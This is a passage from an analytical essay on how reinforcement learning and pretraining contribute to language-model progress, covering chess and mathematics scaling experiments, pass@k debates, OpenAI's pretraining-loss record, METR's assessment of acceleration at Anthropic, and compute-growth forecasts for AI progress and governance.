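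A company that stops improving its base model and puts everything into RL loses both the direct gains from further pretraining and the higher returns to RL that come with it. An estimate of how much pretraining adds to a model's final score is too low if it ignores the RL that will follow. In the chess table, a thousandfold increase in pretraining adds 14 points before RL and 37 after it.

### The check on a mathematics model

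Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model. They pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each one the same imitation training, then up to 3,000 steps of RL on 24,900 mathematics problems.

As in chess, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, the relationship tightened as RL compute grew, and the slope increased almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This is good evidence that the result is not specific to chess. It does not confirm the RL shares, because the researchers trained only one size of language model and did not work out its best split between pretraining and RL.

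The amount of RL was also modest. With 1,024 rollouts per step and at most 4,096 tokens per rollout, 3,000 steps process no more than 12.6 billion tokens. That takes about 8% of the FLOP used to pretrain on 200 billion tokens. For the best-trained checkpoint, the experiment therefore does not reach the budgets at which choosing between pretraining and RL becomes difficult.

Chess differs from language in ways that could shift the balance between pretraining and RL. Answers can be checked exactly, each puzzle has one accepted solution, and a model needs no knowledge of the world. Loss also falls much faster with data in chess, where the fitted exponents imply that ten times more text removes 79% of the loss due to limited data, compared with about 48% in language. Chess pretraining may therefore stop producing useful improvement sooner, which would favor RL earlier than in language. Nearly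 everything in a chess game is relevant to chess puzzles, while most web text has little to do with the tasks that companies use for RL, so loss on general text may be a weaker guide to performance after RL. Shen and colleagues present their numbers as describing how the two stages interact in a controlled setting, not as predictions for language models.

### How model size changes the return on RL

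The chess runs stop well short of the size of commercial models. Tan, Geng and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cover larger ones by starting from models that others had already pretrained. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained 63 models with RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their equation describes the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

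log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

C is RL compute, and E(N) sets the level of the line for a model with N parameters. The exponent k(N) determines how fast errors fall as C grows. It approaches K_max as N grows and equals half of K_max at N₀. For the base models, one set of fits gives a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion parameters, which produce the following values of k(N).

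| Parameters | Exponent k | Errors removed by ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit on size | 0.135 | 27% |

Ten times more RL compute raises accuracy from 50% to about 62% for a 72-billion-parameter model and from 50% to 60% for a 32-billion-parameter model. So a larger model gains more from RL, as in chess, but most of that benefit is already present at 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each of its steps takes less compute, so the same budget allowed more steps.

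The equation has no ceiling short of a perfect score, but Tan and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve that does. It limits the reduction in error from RL to 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. If the S-shaped curve is right, the largest model's advantage over the next largest comes from its better starting point, because RL can't improve it by more than it improves the smaller one. Both curves match the data very closely, so these runs cannot show which is right for much larger amounts of RL.

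Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models and found that the same equation fits. They infer that the optimization process, not the particular base model, governs how RL scales. Their results support this for the shape of the curve but not for its steepness. In the corresponding fits, K_max is 0.128 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models and 0.089 for Llama, so in the limit of very large model size, a tenfold increase in RL would remove 26% of errors for Qwen and 19% for Llama. Something in how the two companies built their models caused this gap, and pretraining is an obvious candidate. The experiment cannot isolate its effect because the researchers did not vary pretraining data while keeping model size fixed.

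The gains were also narrow. RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely changed scores on code and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Pretraining on general text improves all of these subjects. Any exchange rate based on mathematics scores therefore overstates the value of RL if the aim is a model that is better at everything.

### GPT-2 against GPT-3

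An experiment by Hugh Zhang in June 2026 seems at first to favor RL much more strongly. Zhang trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on school mathematics with fine-tuning and RL. On this subject, it nearly matched a fine-tuned model of the next generation, GPT-3, which had used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute.

But the fine-tuning taught GPT-2 to imitate solutions by a newer model, which draw on pretraining and RL that the comparison leaves out of GPT-2's compute. To measure RL's contribution, one has to count only the gain over GPT-2's score after imitation. Even that gain depends partly on the newer model, because imitation can make hard problems learnable for RL, as in the CoScale-RL experiments. The chess models had similar help, since the chess engine Stockfish could pick the continuation they learned to imitate.

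The experiment still shows that GPT-2 had enough capacity for school mathematics and that its original training left much of that capacity unused. It does not show that RL can replace pretraining at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to write the solutions. It also doesn't contradict Ord's millionfold estimate, which is about increasing RL further in a model that already has some, whereas GPT-2 started with none. School mathematics is also only a small part of what improved from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

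### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them reliable

Researchers disagree about what RL does to a model, and how well RL can substitute for pretraining depends on the answer. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their RL-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them with many attempts (large k). Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly strengthens reasoning that the base model already favors.

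An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves 50 problems in 50% of attempts and another 50 in 2%. After RL, it solves the first 50 in 95% of attempts and 25 of the others in 30%, but never solves the remaining 25.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 55% |
| 16 | 64% | 75% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 75% |

RL doubles the score on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve a quarter of the problems. Besides the missing signal from problems with no correct rollout, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this loss to the model's growing concentration on its favored approaches, which can make rare correct solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts and search are most useful on the problems at risk, so losing the ability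 to solve them can make a model worse for agents that rely on search even as its pass@1 improves. That paper's evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds some evidence that RL improves behavior by changing the distribution of a model's final outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors change little.

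Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. If so, comparisons based on short runs would miss the effect. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL teaches models to combine skills from pretraining into new ones. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately learns to compute f(g(x)).

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by tracking individual problems. During ordinary RL, the model began solving some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts and stopped solving others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. When the researchers allowed updates only from problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from problems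 with more successes could lower it. A problem with no successes in eight rollouts may still be solvable, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight rollouts 92% of the time. The result suggests that much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model has nearly mastered, which developers can avoid by dropping those problems.

### Both effects in chess

In chess, researchers can examine the probability a model assigns to every legal move, so Shen and colleagues could see how RL shifted probability among moves as well as whether the final answer was right. They estimated these probabilities for a 50-million-parameter model from 128 reasoning traces per puzzle, before RL and at several points during it.

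If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, raising every move's probability to one fixed power and rescaling would reproduce the change. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the preferences somewhat on average. But by the researchers' measure, this sharpening explained only 17% of the difference between the model before and after RL.

RL's other effects depended on how hard the puzzle was. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. Imitation training spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the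 correct move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

This helps explain the flat pass@16 curves, since the discoveries and the strengthened mistakes partly cancel out. It does not refute Yue and colleagues, because the two studies use different thresholds for counting an ability as already present. The chess analysis treats a move with a probability of 4% as nearly absent, yet that move would appear at least once in 48% of sets of 16 attempts and in almost every set of 256. By the pass@256 standard, making that move more likely makes an existing ability reliable.

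The large-k standard also has a weakness, because it counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. Some of the base model's apparent lead at large k may come from such guesses, so studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer provide a fairer test.

### What each answer implies for a ceiling

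If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, no amount of it could raise pass@1 above the share of problems that the base model can solve at all, and returns would shrink as the score approached that share. Developers could raise this limit only through better pretraining, imitation of a stronger model or some other source of new solutions. The best share of compute to devote to RL would eventually fall.

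That limit could still be far away. Turning a solution that appears once in 256 attempts into one that appears nearly every time cuts a user's inference compute by a factor of up to 256 and saves the work of finding the correct attempt. In subjects where attempts are hard to check, the rare solution was of little practical use before.

If RL can add abilities, the base model determines where RL starts and how fast the model improves, but how far it can improve depends more on the tasks. Each newly solved problem can make somewhat harder ones solvable, so a developer with a steady supply of harder tasks could keep improving the model after progress on one set had flattened. These gains would still take a lot of compute, because the first successes on a hard problem can require many rollouts.

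The distinction between making existing skills more reliable and adding new abilities is less clear on long tasks. If a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job in 0.5% of attempts. Raising the per-step accuracy to 99% increases that to 61%. RL that produces this improvement has only made existing skills more reliable, but the user sees a model that can do a job it almost never completed before. A ceiling measured on short problems may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same training can increase the length of tasks a model completes.

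During RL, the small chess models considered more alternatives and chose better moves, but they did not look further ahead. After 1,000 RL steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's rollouts contained the first four moves of the solution in order, counting both players' moves.

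## What the record of frontier models since late 2025 shows

Ord's October 2025 essay rested partly on the claims that pretraining had stalled, leaving RL and longer thinking as the main ways to improve models, and that cheap RL scaling would end after one more tenfold increase. Frontier models have since improved faster than before, and OpenAI has published figures in which pretraining improves sharply from early 2026. Those figures undercut the first claim. They also make the second harder to test, because a gain in 2026 could come from a better base model, more RL or several other changes.

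### The capability trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can keep rising after individual tests saturate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

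| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2025 | o3, 147.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 7 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 18 |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 27 |

The last reading comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, which gives the previous record as 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Extending the 14-point trend to November 12 gives 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model, so 174 is just below the interval's upper limit.

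The rates in the table are rough, because most readings are uncertain by about three points either way and the best score rises in jumps. For example, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 between its release in June and the middle of August. Still, the first row helps explain why a slowdown looked plausible when Ord wrote. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen at about the same pace as in the years before reasoning models.

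Benjamin Todd's October 2026 article *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* reports that scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, rose from about 27% for o4-mini in April 2025 to 94% for the best models by September 2026. Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The speed-up after 2024 did not extend to every kind of task. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of setting, which would fit the narrow gains in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But the five-attempt limit also restricts how much inference compute can help, so the result does not isolate the effect of RL.

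### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that most other methods harness intelligence that pretraining creates, so tracking pretraining is the key to understanding progress.

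The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in the sample. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.91, or 40%. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, which convert to probabilities as follows.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | OpenAI's description |
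|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the published figures. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

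The sevenfold acceleration is more surprising given the usual power law for pretraining, under which steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller drops in loss. Either OpenAI greatly increased the compute in its pretraining runs or it found much better methods and data.

### Whether pretraining had really stalled

Ord's description of the past fits OpenAI's models well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. The exception during the flat period was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a markedly lower loss.

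But the fall since then is strong evidence that the stall was temporary. gw (2026) gives one plausible account in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outside estimates suggest that a very large training run takes three to four months, so the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for another, larger run or for overlapping runs.

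If gw is right, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI clearing a backlog, which it can do only once, so 0.156 a year is a poor guide to 2027. gw's account also weakens the idea that pretraining had reached a limit, since the stall would have come from a problem that engineers could fix. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

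Some of the shape may come from the measurement. Ord suspects an artefact, and Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the sample is small. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. For GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. If 100 old tokens became 90 new ones and the model predicted the text as a whole equally well, loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. If uncorrected, such a change would make the stall between GPT-4 and its successors look worse than it was, but it could not explain a fall that began in 2026.

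The sample's subject is also a concern, because a model pretrained on more code will predict code better even if it improves less on everything else.

It is also unclear how much compute the improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirming that pretraining still works, but asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Better data and methods can lower loss without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared benchmark scores rather than loss because the models were trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12 times as much compute, better models to 3.7 times as much, and both together to about 44 times as much.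 They caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

### Gains at a similar pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much models improve after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose pretraining losses were about equal, and credits RL with much of the difference in capability. It gives their scores as 127 and 149, a gap of 22 points, while Epoch AI's September data put the gap at 18. Mowshowitz identifies two more pairs from the loss chart.

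| Models with similar pretraining loss | ECI scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21 |

Each of these gains is worth more than a year of progress at the 14-point rate, which is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining loss alone determines what a model can do. But the gains do not measure the effect of RL alone. The later model in each pair reasons for longer, and Ord attributed most of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain to longer reasoning. The later models also benefit from better imitation data, new training tasks and more practice with tools. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning does not lower perplexity, so loss does not reflect this group of improvements.

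Only a short stretch of the past year allows such a comparison with little change in pretraining. The score rose by 4.8 points from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, about a third of a normal year's progress. This is modest evidence that post-training was still improving models when Ord published his essay. From GPT-5.3 onward, pretraining loss was also falling.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

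The most detailed outside study of a developer's recent progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

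The public part of that estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to METR, this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

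Epoch AI's scores show much the same result. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, but this ratio depends heavily on Fable 5.2.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic simply trained with more of everything, but not that it shifted compute from pretraining to RL, which could raise returns without raising total compute.

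A competing explanation attributes most of the speedup to RL. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 with the first reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speedup to AI coding agents, because the agents of that time were too weak. Anthropic's speedup could therefore have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later.

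This is a serious alternative, but Anthropic's scores fit it imperfectly. The company's best score rose by 7.5 points in four months when it released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, then by only 5 points over the next seven months. Anthropic evidently gained from reasoning well before its trend changed. The explanation therefore works only if the later boost came from much more RL, and there are no public figures to check this against.

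Model size may also explain part of the jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden rise with Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the results for public models, but argues that it cannot be the full explanation given the unreleased models in METR's data.

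### What is known about RL in 2026 models

Most of the disclosed figures for RL compute in 2026 come from smaller developers, such as Cursor and Microsoft AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no comparable breakdown for their newest models. They haven't announced a plateau in RL either, but a company would have little reason to announce one. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence about RL, since METR saw internal RL metrics, but the finding concerns Anthropic's research as a whole, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

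Developers have changed the tasks as well as the amount of training. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview from around the release of GPT-5.5, the OpenAI researcher discusses why progress feels sudden, touching on lower error rates at each step, the use of AI inside the company and the spread of RL into real-world work. He also describes a move from verifiable rewards toward judging what helps users, which is messier.

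Pretraining and RL have also become harder to separate. Microsoft AI fed reasoning traces from its RL runs into new base models. Patel and Han write that AI companies clearly use a lot of synthetic data, meaning training text that models produce, though Patel and Han have not tested how well it works. If models improved by RL write good pretraining text, some of the fall in pretraining loss is a return on RL compute.

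RL also influences how developers pretrain. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would be compute-optimal for pretraining alone. This gives them a smaller model of the same quality, which needs less compute for each RL rollout and each later query. Some pretraining compute therefore reduces the compute needed for RL, so counting it all as pretraining understates what RL requires.

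Higher spending on inference could also explain some of the progress. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title, and a commenter there suggests comparing how fast the inference cost of METR's tasks doubles with how fast their length doubles. If, for example, cost doubles every six months and length every four, models are completing more work per dollar, so higher spending cannot be the whole explanation. Better base models, RL and cheaper inference would all remain possible explanations for the rest.

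### Why the gains resist division

Even complete records might not give a single percentage for RL's contribution, because RL and pretraining each raise the return on the other. Suppose a developer combined each of two base models, one old and one new, with each of two RL recipes, one old and one new, and got these invented capability scores.

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 150 | 156 |
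| New base model | 158 | 170 |

The total gain is 20 points. The new RL adds 6 points to the old base model and 12 to the new one, so it accounts for 30% of the gain if the RL is changed first and 60% if the base model is changed first. Outsiders see only the scores for the old base model with the old RL and the new base model with the new RL.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For overall progress to double while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast if compute normally contributes half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributes a third. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3. These methods include better RL recipes, so when an AI agent finds one, the gain counts as AI assistance, algorithmic progress and RL progress at once.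 METR's 80% is therefore compatible with most of the improvement coming through RL.

### What happens to Ord's claims

The claim that pretraining had stalled fairly described OpenAI's base models in October 2025, but it was a bad forecast. Progress sped up over the year, which also counts against Ord's February 2026 expectation of at most a modest slowdown. The argument that AI progress depended on RL alone because pretraining was exhausted is now much weaker.

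A faster overall trend is compatible with any factor from 100 to 10,000, so it does not contradict Ord's exchange rates. If he is right that RL is less efficient than pretraining, a strong revival of pretraining should even help most.

His claim about RL scaling no longer being a small addition to total training compute depends on pretraining budgets as well as on RL. Raising RL from 0.1 units to 1 increases total training compute by 82% when pretraining takes 1 unit, but by only 9% if the developer has first scaled pretraining to 10 units. A revival of pretraining would therefore postpone the point at which scaling RL adds heavily to the total if it came from much larger runs, but not if it came from better data and methods. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

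Researchers inside the companies seem to think RL can still produce gains. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of RL. The warning suggests that Anthropic thinks further gains are possible, but it includes no estimate of the returns.

### Disclosures that would separate the causes

Companies could narrow the uncertainty a good deal by publishing a few figures for each major model:

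- the FLOP used for pretraining and for RL, with generation and discarded rollouts included
- scores at several points during RL, with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed
- scores for the new RL recipe on the previous base model, and for the old recipe on the new one
- the share of pretraining text that RL-trained models wrote

The third item would fill in the two missing cells of the invented table. Developers could run it on smaller models, but they would need to include more than one size because Tan and colleagues found that RL's effect grows with model size. Fixing the number of reasoning tokens would separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer thinking, which the o1 and o3 charts did not do.

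Anthropic has already given METR data on pretraining, RL and the compute devoted to each, which shows that outside evaluators can examine such records without full publication. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain how to combine it. Records of whatever training a company happened to do are weaker evidence than runs in which it changes one factor at a time.

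## What continued or diminishing returns would imply for AI progress

If RL mostly makes models reliable at things people already know how to do, their capabilities will stay near what human data supports, but they could go far beyond that if models can keep learning from their own attempts. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from RL.

### Human data and the model's own experience

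In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that experience will become the main source of improvement. In their view, AI companies have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will, and this data doesn't contain new theorems and discoveries. They argue that a fixed procedure for making synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because a model soon outgrows it. Instead, they think the data has to come from the model's interaction with an environment, so that the data improves as the model does.

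AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language, started from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton think human judgment limits what other kinds of training can achieve. When a rater scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn strategies that the rater undervalues. They propose rewards measured in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or tensile strength for a materials-design system. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward would combine heart rate, sleep and steps, with adjustments for the user's feedback.

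Silver and Sutton's argument is most convincing where a computer can check results in seconds, as in formal proof. A reward based on a user's fitness takes months to arrive and depends on much besides the model's advice, so it gives even less information per unit of time than a grade on a long agent task. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems mastered games but never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. Their claim that learning from human data was slowing also looks weaker after OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026.

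### How compute growth sets the pace

In OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 15 points on AIME. The table applies that slope, and one twice as steep, to different rates of compute growth. No single test has enough points to measure decades of such gains, so the points represent progress across a series of increasingly hard tests.

| Growth in RL compute | Tenfold increases per year | Points per year at 15 per tenfold | Points per year at 30 per tenfold |
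|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 3 | 45 | 90 |
| Fourfold a year | 0.60 | 9 | 18 |
| Twofold a year | 0.30 | 4.5 | 9 |

RL compute can grow tenfold every few months only while it is a small part of the training budget. Suppose it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. RL compute matches pretraining compute after ten months, having grown about 316-fold and added 37.5 points. If both then grow fourfold a year, the next 37.5 points take just over four years. Progress from RL compute slows to a fifth of its earlier rate, even though each tenfold increase still adds 15 points.

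Fourfold growth may not last either. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. A company that uses a tenth of the world's AI compute can get a one-time tenfold increase by taking over the rest. Financial risk also limits growth. In Patel's February 2026 interview, Amodei said that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars a year of compute for 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

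### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

Epoch AI forecast this slowdown in May 2025. It expected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, RL training would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. RL compute would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

The compute part of the forecast held up well for at least one company. Two months later, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures showing whether or when they reached the same point.

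The expected slowdown in capability growth did not last, if it happened at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew slowly between April and October 2025, but its growth rate then more than doubled. Epoch AI had allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might account for most of the gains and could keep models improving after compute growth slowed. Renewed progress in pretraining and AI help with research, neither of which the forecast discussed, probably contributed too.

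AI progress also sped up less in the earlier period, when scaling RL took little compute, than the AIME arithmetic implies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that the length of tasks AI systems can complete began growing 40% faster that October. If RL on mathematics drove general capability, a fivefold difference in pace would have been plausible. The April 2024 change also came five months before OpenAI introduced o1, so RL may not explain all of it.

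### If returns stay log-linear and steep

If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 30 points, as much as Ord found for a tenfold increase in inference compute, then fourfold annual growth in RL compute would add 18 points a year. It could also lower the cost of using models, because a fourfold increase in RL could replace a fourfold increase in reasoning. The number of tokens needed for a given score would then fall by three quarters each year, before any savings from better chips or software.

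Under these conditions, money for compute largely determines who can keep up. A rival with a tenth of the leader's RL compute is 30 points behind and would need ten times as many tokens on every query to close the gap through longer reasoning. If both companies' compute grows fourfold a year, the rival needs 20 months to reach the leader's current level.

Steep returns also make a faster takeoff more likely, meaning a period in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. Better training methods act like extra compute, so when returns to compute are steep, AI systems that find such methods can raise capability substantially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms are worth about 3.5 times more compute each year. That figure comes from general training, so it gives only a rough idea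 of the effect in RL.

| Annual growth | Points per year at 15 per tenfold | Points per year at 30 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, methods 3.5× | 17 | 34 |
| Compute 4×, methods improving three times as fast | 34 | 67 |

Tripling the speed of research on methods roughly doubles the rate of progress at either slope, because compute grows at the same rate as before. The steeper slope still makes a feedback loop more likely, since the same research produces AI systems that are better at research.

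### If returns stay log-linear but shallow

If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points, each yearly quadrupling adds 9 points and halves the tokens needed to reach a given score. A rival with a tenth of the compute is still 20 months behind, but the gap is only 15 points, which it could close by using about 3.2 times as many tokens per query. Smaller developers could therefore offer similar results at a higher price, at least on tasks where longer reasoning helps.

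Ord expects returns of this kind, and therefore slower progress from compute and longer timelines. He set out the consequences for governance in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025). If new capabilities depend on using 100 times more inference, a company's chips can run only 1% as many copies of a new model when it is ready. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers' wages. Society would then have some time to study such systems before companies could profitably use them everywhere.

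Long reasoning also makes stolen or openly released model weights less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for inference. But it undermines laws that single out models by training compute, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule probably fails at such extremes, because many ways of using extra inference stop improving performance before that point.

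The same essay describes how inference could instead produce a fast takeoff. A company could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved this way. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it reached a plateau after 40 days. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, which might reach their plateau much sooner. If it did work, capability could rise quickly inside a company without outsiders knowing, so he recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans for greater ones.

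### If better base models and new tasks keep raising the ceiling

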